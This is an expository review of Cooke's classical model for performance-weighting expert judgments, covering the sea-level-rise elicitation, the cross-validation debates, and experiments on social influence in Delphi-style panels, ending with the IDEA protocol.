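An expert's information score is the average of I over the calibration questions. On an interval from 0 to 100, percentile estimates of 20, 40 and 70 give r = (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) and I = 0.39. Estimates of 38, 40 and 43 give r = (0.38, 0.02, 0.03, 0.57) and I = 2.40. The second range is a tenth as wide, and its score is about six times as high.

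True values affect this score only when they widen the interval. One panelist's extreme guess also widens it, which raises everyone else's score, so information scores from different panels aren't strictly comparable.

### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, unless statistical accuracy is below a cutoff α:

w = statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy ≥ α; otherwise w = 0

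The analyst then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. The table uses a cutoff of 0.01 and adds expert C, who tends to guess somewhat low. The information scores are invented.

| Expert | True values per bin | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 64% |
| B | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 2.4 | 0.00001 | 0 |
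| C | 0, 3, 5, 2 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.37 | 36% |

Expert B has by far the highest information score but would receive only about 0.001% of the weight, even without a cutoff. If A, B and C put the chance of a sea-level rise above one meter at 20%, 60% and 10% respectively, performance weighting gives a combined estimate of about 16%, compared with 30% under equal weights.

Accuracy mostly determined the weights in the ice-sheet study too. Bamber and colleagues found that the experts' information scores differed by less than a factor of three, while their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.52 down to about 0.00000001. The expert with the highest information score had a statistical accuracy of 0.000007. Information affected the ranking only among experts with similar accuracy. Expert 14 was less accurate than expert 3 but received more weight (30% against 28%) because expert 14's ranges were narrower.

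### The cutoff and honest reporting

Cooke's theory requires a positive cutoff but doesn't specify its size. In the standard procedure, the analyst starts with all the experts, pools their distributions, and scores the pool on the calibration questions as if it were an expert. The analyst then removes the expert with the lowest statistical accuracy and repeats the calculation until one expert is left. Finally, the analyst chooses the cutoff whose pool has the highest product of statistical accuracy and information.

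One could instead search for the weights that give the pool the best score, but Cooke found that these generally don't reflect how well the individual experts performed, and he didn't want anyone's influence to look haphazard.

The standard procedure would have set the ice-sheet cutoff at 0.399 and left two experts, both from the Washington workshop. Bamber and colleagues wanted both workshops represented, so they chose 0.01, a common threshold in statistical tests, and kept eight experts, six from Washington and two from London. The product of the pool's scores fell only from 0.49 to 0.48. The choice was sensible, but organizers should name their rule before they see the forecasts it produces.

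The cutoff also discourages exaggeration. Information has no upper limit, so without a cutoff, experts could in principle make up for terrible accuracy by stating extremely narrow ranges. But too many true values would fall outside those ranges, so the experts' statistical accuracy would drop toward zero as questions accumulate, and the cutoff would remove their weight. Ranges that are too wide also fail eventually, because too few true values fall outside them. In the long run, experts should get the most weight by stating the percentiles they really believe. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*.

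This argument has a weakness. Calleo notes that critics deny that statistical accuracy is a proper scoring rule, and it isn't hard to cheat, because the score depends only on how many true values fall into each bin across all the questions. Suppose all ten questions ask for percentages. An expert who knows nothing can put all three percentiles near 0 on one question and near 100 on another. On four more, the expert puts the 5th percentile near 0 and the other two near 100. On the last four, the expert puts the 5th and 50th near 0 and the 95th near 100. The true values will almost certainly fall as (1, 4, 4, 1), for a score of 0.83. Anyone who looked at the expert's answers would notice the pattern, so someone needs to check them as well as the score.

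### Averaging distributions and averaging percentiles

Once the weights are set, the analyst combines the experts' distributions in a linear pool. Averaging the percentiles from the questionnaire instead can give a misleading result. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are [0, 1] and [10, 11]. Averaging their 5th percentiles and their 95th percentiles gives [5, 6]. Neither expert believes that the true value is there, and the combined range is just as narrow as each of theirs.

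This happens because the width of the averaged range is always the average of the experts' widths, however far apart their answers are, so the range doesn't show their disagreement. If each expert's distribution is built as described above, the equally weighted pool puts less than half a percent of its probability between 5 and 6, and its 90% range runs from about 0.05 to 10.95. The pool's median is still 5.5, a value both experts reject. An evaluator who scores a model against such a panel therefore needs the whole distribution.

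The difference occurs in real panels. For the ground-beef question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533 contaminated samples, but the medians of the pooled distributions were close to the true value of 200. Cooke also tested *harmonic weighting*, which is equivalent to averaging percentiles, on 33 panels. In 18 of them, a statistical test would reject the combined distribution at the 5% level because it fitted the true values so badly.

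Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues recommended averaging percentiles in 2013. This can make sense if experts have the same evidence and differ only through noise, because a pooled distribution would then be wider than any expert's real uncertainty. But analysts rarely know that these conditions hold. When glaciologists disagree about whether tall ice cliffs will collapse, the forecast should show the gap between their answers.

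The ice sheets' percentiles can't be added to get the percentile of their total either. For 2300 with 5°C of warming, the 95th percentiles for the three ice sheets sum to 1,208 cm, but the 95th percentile of their total is 966 cm, because all three are unlikely to reach such high values at once. How unlikely depends on whether the processes are connected, so Bamber and colleagues asked the experts, for example, how probable it was that Greenland's runoff would exceed their own 95th percentile if its discharge did. They used the answers to build a joint distribution for each weighted expert, then drew random samples from it to calculate the totals.

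### How weighting changed the forecast

With 5°C of warming, the performance-weighted panel's median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 51 cm, with a 90% range of 7 to 178 cm. With 2°C, the median was 26 cm and the range 3 to 81 cm. Adding the expansion of warmer seawater, melting glaciers and changes in water stored on land brought the total for 5°C to a median of 111 cm and a 95th percentile of 238 cm.

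Bamber and colleagues also calculated the result with other weights. The table shows the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 with 5°C of warming, in centimeters. Unlike the figures above, it excludes the 7.6 cm that would come from ice loss continuing at its 2000–2010 rate.

| Experts and weights | Links between processes | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experts, performance weights | Included | −1 | 43 | 170 |
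| The same eight, equal weights | Included | −1 | 46 | 179 |
| Two experts, performance weights | Ignored | 1 | 51 | 130 |
| All 20 experts, equal weights | Ignored | 12 | 81 | 177 |

Weighting the eight experts equally or unequally makes little difference to the result. Leaving experts out has a much larger effect, and reducing the panel from 20 experts to two lowers the median by 30 cm. The calibration questions therefore affected the result mainly by excluding experts, who on average expected more melting. The excluded experts might still be right about 2100. Their ranges fitted the 16 known answers poorly, but that is a reason to discount their forecasts only if the same fault affects their judgments about the future.

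On the calibration questions, the performance-weighted pool of eight experts had a statistical accuracy of 0.63 and an information score of 0.76, compared with 0.13 and 0.55 for the equally weighted pool of all 20. This comparison favors performance weighting because the same questions determined the weights, but Cooke and colleagues report that performance weighting usually also does better on questions not used to set the weights.

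Sixteen questions are too few to identify the best individuals reliably. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the optimized weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%. The pool that Bamber and colleagues used was steadier. Removing any one question or expert changed it little compared with how much the experts differed from each other.

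Experts who scored well still disagreed with each other. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, reanalyzed the forecast for 2100 with 5°C of warming. Experts 3 and 14, who together hold 58% of the weight, expected average contributions to sea level of 79 cm and 43 cm.

The upper end of the forecast depends partly on the experts' judgments about how ice-sheet processes are linked, but the calibration questions tested only their percentile estimates. In the reanalysis, the chance that the ice sheets alone add more than two meters to sea level by 2100 is 1% if the processes are independent and 4.8% with the links that the experts described. Hanea and Nane cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at estimating percentiles tended to be worse at judging links.

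### What a benchmark builder needs

A benchmark builder who wants to use the classical model needs target questions about quantities that someone could measure, at least in principle, and ten or more calibration questions in the same format whose answers the panelists don't know and can't look up. The experts must agree to a test that may give their answers no weight. The builder also needs a qualified analyst to run the process. Cooke and colleagues consider finding one the hardest part, because the analyst must understand p-values and relative information and be able to explain them to experts and clients. They also recommend having a specialist in the subject on the analysis team, and they advise against mailing out questionnaires and using whatever comes back.

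If the builder publishes each expert's answers, others can check the weights or try different ones. Bamber and colleagues published their experts' answers, so *Scalable Delphi* could compare the original panel with a 2026 re-run that used AI panelists.

Medical replies fit the method less well. A physician's verdict that a reply was cautious enough is a label, so it can't fall between two percentiles. The builder could still ask physicians to estimate related numbers, such as how many of 1,000 patients with a given kind of chest pain turn out to have a heart attack. The scores would show which physicians judge that risk well, but not how much risk is acceptable in a reply.

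Experts cannot be calibrated on pure value questions. Cooke and colleagues suggest thinking of expert judgment as a substitute for a measurement that is feasible in principle but not in practice. No measurement, however expensive, would show whether a rich country should admit more immigrants, and any question similar enough to test the same judgment has the same problem. Experts could be scored on factual questions, such as how immigration affected wages in a particular city, but a high score would give them no special authority on how much a migrant's gain should count against a local worker's loss.

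## Tests of performance weighting against equal weighting

In the ice-sheet study, performance weighting beat equal weighting on the same calibration questions that had set the weights, which is a weak test. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found the same advantage in all but one of 33 professional studies. But performance weighting usually gives little or no weight to most of a panel, so an evaluator who wants to use it needs evidence that the remaining experts are also better on other questions.

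Most of the evidence comes from a public database of studies that used the classical model. The older part covers 45 studies up to 2006, which had 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 calibration questions each. Later studies are more uniform and better funded. By 2020 there were 49 of them, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions in total, on subjects as different as hemophilia and Asian carp in Lake Erie.

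### Splitting the calibration questions

Performance weighting and equal weighting can rarely be scored on the target quantities themselves, because organizers consult experts on quantities that nobody can measure in time. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reports that the targets were later observed in only a few studies.

Analysts use cross-validation. They set the performance weights with some of the calibration questions (the training set) and compare the performance-weighted and equal-weighted combinations on the rest (the test set).

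Testing performance weighting against equal weighting on held-out questions is difficult when a study has only ten or so questions, because a small training set can't reliably identify the good experts. Cooke considered a hypothetical, badly overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. On five questions, that expert has a 24% chance of getting a higher statistical accuracy score than an expert whose percentiles are perfect, and on ten questions the chance is still 14%. A small test set also makes it hard to distinguish the performance-weighted combination from the equal-weighted one. Analysts can make up for this only by pooling many studies.

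### The leave-one-out dispute

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, set the experts' weights using the others, and used those weights to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to performance weighting would occur about 21% of the time.

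In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) checked half of Clemen's numbers and confirmed them, but he preferred a different test. He took 13 studies with at least 16 calibration questions each, split each study's questions into halves, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. This would happen by chance about once in 800 tries if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't quite, since each study supplies two comparisons with the same experts. Counted by study, performance weighting won both halves in nine, lost both in two and split the other two. This is still good evidence, though some wins mean little. In a soil study, both methods had a statistical accuracy of 0.001 on one half and 0.0001 on the other, and Cooke counted both halves as wins for performance weighting.

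Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng repeated Clemen's procedure on more of the database. Across 28 studies, they found that performance weighting did significantly better than equal weighting, but *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), which covers 40 studies, reports no significant difference. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's scores differ a lot from those in the original studies.

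Cooke also argued that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Experts who answered the removed question badly gain weight because that result no longer counts against them, and they then help to predict the answer to that question.

He illustrated this with a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert put the chance of heads at 80% and another put it at 20%. Both forecasts fit the data equally well, so each expert gets half the weight and the combined chance of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining data favor the first expert by four to one, so the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The combined chance of heads is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the removed tail gets a chance of only 32%. Whichever toss the analyst removes, its outcome gets 32% instead of 50%, so the likelihood of all ten is multiplied by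 (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about 0.01.

The example overstates the problem, because it assumes exactly five heads and five tails. With seven heads and three tails, the procedure makes the weighting look better than it would on new tosses of a fair coin. If the analyst scores each toss by the logarithm of its predicted probability, these effects balance out over many sets of tosses. But the classical model scores a whole set of answers at once, so the effects may not balance out, and Cooke may be right about his own method. The procedure is also unstable. In a 23-question study of atmospheric dispersion, removing a single question could move one expert's weight to anywhere between 40% and 100%.

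### Trying every split

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance*, tried every possible split. Ten questions allow 1,022 splits. Seventeen allow 131,070, which take a fast PC more than a day to run. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 45 of 62 studies. Not all 62 were independent, because Eggstaff et al. had divided some large studies into parts to save computing time. Colson and Cooke excluded the divided studies and those that overlapped with their own data, and performance weighting did better in 31 of the remaining 40.

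They then ran the same code, with some errors corrected, on the 33 newer studies. The table shows how the result depends on the size of the training set. The score is the product of statistical accuracy and information.

| Share of questions used for training | Studies favoring performance weighting (of 33) | Probability of at least this many by luck | Average ratio of scores, performance to equal weighting |
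|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 4% | 1.22 |
| 20% | 19 | 24% | 1.25 |
| 40% | 20 | 15% | 1.26 |
| 60% | 24 | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| 80% | 26 | 0.1% | 1.44 |
| 90% | 25 | 0.2% | 1.53 |

Colson and Cooke had good reasons to base their main conclusion on the 80% split, where 26 of 33 studies favored performance weighting. Weights based on one or two questions hardly resemble the ones a real study would use, and weights fluctuate less once the training set includes about 70% of the questions. But in 2013 Cooke had recommended training on less than half of the questions and testing on at least eight. For a study with ten questions, that means training on 10% or 20% of them, and the table shows much weaker results for those splits.

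The studies added later are better evidence because the 80% rule was already in place. In 2020, Cooke and colleagues applied it to all 49 studies, and performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 42. Unless recalculation changed some of the original 33 results, performance weighting did better in all 16 new studies.

Performance weighting does not beat equal weighting in every study. In the "San Diego" study, its score at the 80% split was 0.44 times that of equal weighting, although it had scored better on the questions used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke found that the best predictor of where the method would succeed was the statistical accuracy of the panel's best expert. The number of experts or questions did not predict success. In 12 of the 33 studies, the weighted combination was in effect the panel's best expert alone, with exactly the same scores.

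### Narrower ranges, more misses

Performance weighting does better than equal weighting in these comparisons because its distributions are more informative. In the 33 studies, its information score was about twice as high once the training set included half of the questions. Doubling the score roughly halves the width of a 90% range.

Performance weighting was less statistically accurate than equal weighting. Across the 49 studies, its average score on the test questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues call this a modest penalty and note that a perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5 on a long test. These scores are hard to interpret, but they can be roughly converted into how often the 90% ranges contained the true value. If every test set has two questions, as it does when a study has ten, and misses are equally likely to fall above or below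 the ranges, an average of 0.54 would be expected from ranges that contain about 88% of the true values, and an average of 0.43 from ranges that contain about 74%.

Performance weighting gives ranges about half as wide as equal weighting does, but about a quarter of the true values may fall outside them instead of an eighth. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. In the combined score, doubling the information makes up for halving the statistical accuracy. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues report that Robert Winkler considers informativeness more important than calibration in most cases. They disagree, and value certainty only when it comes with good calibration. Someone deciding the height of a sea wall would probably agree with them. A benchmark builder has a similar reason for caution, because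 a reference distribution that is too narrow penalizes models for justified uncertainty.

### Best guesses

Many users only want a single number. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways to get one, using the simplest, an average of the experts' medians, as the benchmark. They report that pooling the experts' distributions and taking the median of the pool improved on this benchmark by 46% with equal weights and by 65% with performance weights.

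The benchmark's error was typically 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool, so the pools reduced error by about 32% and 39%. The paper overstates these reductions as 46% and 65%. Most of the improvement comes from asking experts for distributions and pooling them, which requires no calibration questions. Performance weighting reduces the remaining error by only about 12%, and this figure was measured on the same questions that set the weights.

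In Eggstaff and colleagues' splits, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74% of about 75 million predictions, although these predictions reuse the same few hundred questions many times. An earlier experiment that Cooke mentions found no significant difference between the medians. The classical model doesn't weight experts by the accuracy of their medians, so any gain in that accuracy is a side benefit.

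### Scrambling the experts

All these comparisons assume that some experts are better than others at judging uncertainty. The differences in their scores might instead come from fatigue, distraction or a lucky set of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the answers to each calibration question among the experts on a panel, so that each "scrambled expert" had a mixture of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times per panel and compared the scrambled experts' scores with those of the real experts.

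If the differences between experts were only noise, shuffling answers among them would have no systematic effect on the panel's average score. If a panel has a few consistently good experts, shuffling mixes their answers with those of overconfident colleagues. The average score then drops, because statistical accuracy falls steeply with each extra miss. The real panel's average was above the middle of the shuffled results in 42 of 49 studies. It was above the 95th percentile in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Cooke and colleagues estimate that expert differences might be pure noise in about a fifth of the panels.

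This is convincing evidence that experts differ in a lasting way, at least within one set of calibration questions. Such differences are necessary for performance weighting to help, but they don't guarantee that it will. Cooke and colleagues argue that equal weighting could do at least as well as performance weighting only if the differences were noise, so disproving the noise hypothesis also disproves the case for equal weighting. This doesn't follow, because experts can differ in ability while the analyst has too few questions to measure the differences well, or while the weaker experts' errors happen to cancel.

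Economists have long been puzzled that simple averages of forecasts often beat averages whose weights are supposed to be optimal (Elliott and Liao, 2025, *Combining Forecasts*). The usual explanation is that analysts estimate the weights with error, but Elliott and Liao point out that this works only if even perfect weights would improve accuracy only a little. They discuss point forecasts with weights estimated by regression, so the puzzle may not apply to a method that mostly removes badly overconfident people. It is still a reason to require evidence for each new use of weights.

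### Critics and outside tests

In a 2015 critique of the classical model, Gene Rowe, a co-author of the 1999 review of Delphi, and Fergus Bolger argued that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure to base weights on. Cooke (2015) replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that they had not used the extensive public data on expert performance in their evaluation. Bolger and Rowe (2015) answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments could settle whether unequal weights are useful.

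Cooke's complaint was fair, and the scrambling test has since weakened the claim that nobody can measure the differences. But Bolger and Rowe were right to want another kind of evidence. The studies in the database were organized to inform decisions, not to compare ways of weighting, and analysts who use the method chose the calibration questions.

Hanea and colleagues used data from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Participants estimated the probability of geopolitical events whose outcomes were usually known within a year. From the third year on, the organizers put the previous year's best performers in a separate group without telling them. That group did better than the others, but the difference was not significant. Only one year had enough data to calculate Cooke's weights. Within the group of top performers, they did slightly better than equal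 weighting that year, but again not significantly. There was little room for improvement because the group's members were already strong forecasters.

*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) compared the methods in ecology. Fifty-eight experts in eight groups answered 13 emailed questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would find. The typical group's statistical accuracy was 0.36 with both equal weights and Cooke's optimized weights, while optimized weights raised its information score from 1.14 to roughly 1.6. But with optimized weights, some groups' best estimates were less accurate than the median individual's.

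Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weighting can help but is not guaranteed to. They set and tested the weights on the same questions, so even this qualified result may be too favorable. The result was also sensitive to two questions whose true value was zero, because the scoring software counted ranges that started just above zero as misses. When the researchers adjusted those two values, the median statistical accuracy of the pooled distributions rose above 0.5.

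Apart from these studies, people close to the method did much of the validation. Cooke developed it and co-wrote both of the large analyses. Thomas Mazzuchi, who worked with Eggstaff on the exhaustive splits, later became Cooke's co-author. Colson and Cooke regard Eggstaff's code as the only cross-validation code that fully agrees with the standard software, though it too needed corrections after publication. The data are public, so outsiders can check the results, but recent independent checks are scarce. Calleo's 2026 work on dependent questions examines the score and does not test whether the weights improve predictions.

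### From calibration questions to target questions

Cross-validation can show that experts' skill on some calibration questions carries over to other calibration questions. Using the weights also requires assuming that this skill carries over to the target questions. Cross-validation can't test that assumption, because the training and test sets both consist of questions with known answers. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not extend to the targets if the differences between experts come from circumstances specific to the calibration session.

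The assumption is more plausible for some skills than for others. Giving ranges that are too narrow is probably a habit, and an expert who does it on 16 questions about glaciers will likely do it on the next 72 in the same format. Knowledge may transfer less easily, since a glaciologist who knows recent snowfall data well has no obvious advantage in judging whether tall ice cliffs will collapse by 2100. Even good judgment about uncertainty could fail over long periods, because experts can learn from experience how wide a range to give for last year's melting but have had no feedback on forecasts for the next century.

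The tournament comes closest to a direct test, because the organizers selected people by their performance on one year's questions and scored them on the next year's. But the two sets of questions were very similar. Hemming and colleagues say it would be useful to know how much calibration questions can differ from the target questions and still predict performance, and that deciding which questions are relevant is often subjective.

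A benchmark builder could get some evidence on this within a single study by asking some calibration questions about measurements already taken and others about events a year away. If the experts who do well on the past questions also do well on the coming year, the builder has some reason to trust their weights on questions further ahead. If they don't, weighting the whole panel equally is safer. Colson and Cooke make a similar suggestion for panels where performance weighting outperforms equal weighting only on the questions used to set the weights.

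## Herding experiments and the IDEA protocol

On many panels, panelists change their answers once they see what the others think. In RAND's almanac experiments, seeing the group's median improved the result slightly. Two later experiments, both published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, seem to conflict on whether such feedback helps.

### The Zurich experiment

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) divided 144 students at ETH Zurich into 12 groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six facts about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders registered in 2006. They answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's mean for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nothing for the remaining two.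 The questions assigned to each condition varied between groups, so every question appeared in every condition. Students earned money for each answer within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, but nothing for agreeing with each other.

A few students guessed far too high, which made the ordinary mean almost useless. Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006, and the mean of the first answers was 838. The researchers therefore used the *geometric mean*, which they calculated by averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting the result back. The geometric mean of the first answers to the murder question was 174.

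When students saw each other's answers, the spread had shrunk a lot by the last round, but the group's error on the logarithmic scale hardly changed, with no significant gain in accuracy. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's answers. The researchers measured this by counting how many of the 12 answers lay on each side of the truth and taking the smaller number, so 6 is the best possible score and 0 means that the truth lies outside the whole range. Groups with feedback scored about one point lower than groups without it. The students' confidence also rose compared with the condition without feedback.

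The individual students did become more accurate, as the psychologist Simon Farrell pointed out in a response. This follows from an identity that holds for any set of answers:

(mean − truth)² = average of (answer − truth)² − average of (answer − mean)²

The last term measures the spread. If it shrinks while the left side stays the same, the panelists' average squared error must shrink by the same amount. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) replied that the result could still be considered "a collective tunnel vision".

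Both sides have a point, because they consider the effect on different people. A student who sees 11 other answers gains information and is right to use it. The organizer already had all 12 answers, and learns nothing from their moving closer together unless the way the answers change reveals who knows more.

### Groups of forty

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that it can. They recruited 1,040 people online, put them in groups of 40, and asked them to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. After giving a private first answer, participants twice saw the average answer of their "neighbors" and could revise their own.

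In 13 *decentralized* groups, everyone had four neighbors and therefore about the same influence. In 13 *centralized* groups, one randomly chosen person was connected to all the others, who saw only that person's answer. Another 320 people, in eight control groups, revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The table shows the average error of the groups' mean answers, in standard deviations of the first answers.

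| Group | First answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| No information about others | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Centralized, central person pulls toward the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralized, central person pulls away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The error fell in 12 of the 13 decentralized groups. In the centralized groups, the result depended on which side of the group's mean the central person's estimate was. An organizer could hardly have picked a good central person in advance, because accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted accuracy on another (the average correlation was about 0.03 to 0.04).

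Becker and colleagues model a revision as a weighted average:

new answer = a × old answer + (1 − a) × neighbors' average

Here *a* is the weight that people give to their own opinion. If *a* is unrelated to accuracy, answers in a decentralized group converge around the original mean, which doesn't change. The mean improves if accurate people have a higher *a*, because their answers then count for more. Accurate people did have a higher *a*, and the mean improved. Among people equally far from their neighbors' average, those with larger errors made larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.25. Dalkey had seen the same weak pull toward the truth in his almanac data.

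Accuracy barely carried over from one question to the next, so general skill at estimating doesn't fully explain why these people stood by their answers. They may have recognized which of their guesses had a sound basis. Becker and colleagues also suggest that people who concentrate on the task might answer better and pay less attention to others.

### Why the two experiments differ

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Feedback reduced the error in the decentralized groups by only about 11%, and an effect of that size would have been easy to miss in the Zurich groups, which had 12 members each. Lorenz and colleagues saw a slight decline in error, especially when students saw the mean. They attribute it to a coincidence of their questions, in which most answers were too low and the ordinary mean was far too high, so the mean pulled answers up toward the truth. Most of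 the candy and coin guesses were also too low, and moving toward the mean brought many of them closer to the truth. On a question that most people overestimate, moving toward the mean could make answers less accurate.

The larger experiment also supports the Zurich team's warning about narrow ranges. In its decentralized groups, the standard deviation of the answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55, much more steeply than the error did. The typical error of the mean therefore rose from about 0.7 to about 1.1 times the group's own standard deviation, so the groups became more overconfident, judged by their spread, even as they became more accurate.

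Equal influence isn't always best. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with similar influence among members when their initial estimates were roughly symmetrical, but with concentrated influence when a few estimates were extremely high. This is because extreme estimates strongly affect the mean, while a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have given one.

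This isn't a good reason for a panel organizer to appoint a leader, because feeding back the median, as RAND did, is a simpler way to handle extreme answers. The median also limits the effect of pranks, such as those in Zurich, where some students entered absurdly large numbers, apparently to see how far they could move the group's mean.

### False feedback

Organizers can find out how much of the convergence comes from the feedback itself by showing panelists false feedback. Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes. They had more than enough expertise to produce reasonable answers on their own. Tolon then showed them a false group response, and most tended to move toward it.

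*The statistical manipulation of Delphi statements*, a dissertation, describes similar experiments with groups of officers. The experimenter mostly succeeded in steering the group to a value chosen in advance, and extra rounds made this easier. The manipulation worked even in a Delphi that probed the officers' values. It also affected how closely the answers converged. In later rounds, the officers tended to shift their ratings of their own competence toward the middle of the scale. Dalkey recommended using such ratings, among other things, to judge a panel's accuracy, so an organizer should collect them before showing any feedback.

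These results strengthen Sackman's complaint that a Delphi consensus is partly a product of suggestion, because evidence about the subject can't explain why a group converges on an invented number. But the experiments don't show that honest feedback makes answers worse. The participants had no reason to suspect a trick, and someone who believes that a whole panel of qualified people got a different answer has good reason to reconsider. Because nobody can tell from the final answers whether the number panelists moved toward was well-founded, a panel's record should include exactly what the organizers showed them in each round.

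### The same convergence with opposite results

Suppose five cardiologists estimate how many of 1,000 patients with a certain kind of chest pain are having a heart attack. The true number is 45. Their first answers are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the organizer tells them that the mean is 60. In one scenario, the two with the highest answers then adopt the mean, and in another, the two with the lowest do.

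| | Answers | Mean | Error of the mean | Spread (variance) | Average squared error of panelists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 60 | 15 | 200 | 425 |
| High answers move | 40, 50, 60, 60, 60 | 54 | 9 | 64 | 145 |
| Low answers move | 60, 60, 60, 70, 80 | 66 | 21 | 64 | 505 |

In both versions, the variance falls from 200 to 64 and three of the five panelists end up with the same answer. The panel's error drops from 15 to 9 when the high answers move. It rises to 21 when the low answers move, and the true number then lies outside the panel's range. In each row, subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives the square of the panel's error, as the identity requires.

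The median is 60 throughout, so a panel that reported medians would become neither more nor less accurate. It would still look much more certain after the second round, without justification in either case.

### Who changes their answer

Whether a real panel resembles the good version or the bad one depends partly on the question. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a Delphi-like experiment in which people influenced each other substantially, even on purely logical questions. Participants who had admitted they were undecided did most of the learning. But the group's final accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently and wrongly. On a tricky question, the people who don't change their answers may be the ones with the misconception.

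*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using people's resistance to feedback to improve the group's estimate. The evidence from the groups of forty suggests that this should work for estimating the number of candies in a jar, but it would backfire on a panel of cardiologists if the most stubborn member were defending an outdated textbook rule.

Specialists, however, move away from the group's median as well as toward it. *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels* covers two online panels in which 55 participants rated 38 items, discussed them, and rated them again. They changed 47% of their answers, with 28% of all answers moving toward the group's median and 19% moving away. A report that gave only the final level of agreement would hide most of this movement, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel.

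Some changes in panelists' scores have nothing to do with pressure to conform. In *'Vicarious thinking' was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, Fish, MacLennan and colleagues studied three surveys about which outcomes cancer researchers should measure. They found that participants often changed a score after considering someone else's point of view, and that seeing the group's results helped them do this. A surgeon who rates incontinence as more important after thinking about why others scored it highly has learned something relevant.

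In a RAND study, *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) gave two groups 20 general-knowledge questions. Telling people their own percentile in the group was no more useful than giving them only the usual median and quartiles. Adding one relevant fact produced a significant gain in accuracy, and people also changed more of their answers. So it is not a bad sign in itself when people change many answers between rounds.

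Enlarging the group is a less promising way to improve revisions. In a forecasting experiment, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, found that group size had no effect on how much people's forecasts improved, though people were least likely to change their minds in groups of intermediate size.

### How the IDEA protocol works

These findings suggest that panelists should share facts and reasons but answer in private. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which researchers in Melbourne helped develop, works this way. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* sets out the steps.

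The organizers recruit a diverse group. Each panelist investigates the question alone and submits a private first estimate. When the question concerns a quantity, panelists usually give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. The organizers combine these estimates and show each panelist how theirs compare with the rest of the group's.

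A facilitator then leads a discussion. Panelists explain what evidence they used, question each other's reasoning, and clear up different readings of the question. They don't have to agree. Afterwards, everyone submits another estimate, again privately and anonymously. The organizers combine these final estimates by formula, using either equal weights or, if the panel has answered calibration questions, Cooke's weights.

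Unlike Delphi, IDEA lets panelists talk to each other, and unlike the Sheffield method, it keeps their individual answers. The ice-sheet experts also talked before answering alone, but they gave no estimates before the discussion, so nobody can measure how much it changed their minds. A first round of estimates might also have exposed that panel's misunderstanding about Antarctic ice, because four experts read the term differently and their figures would have stood out.

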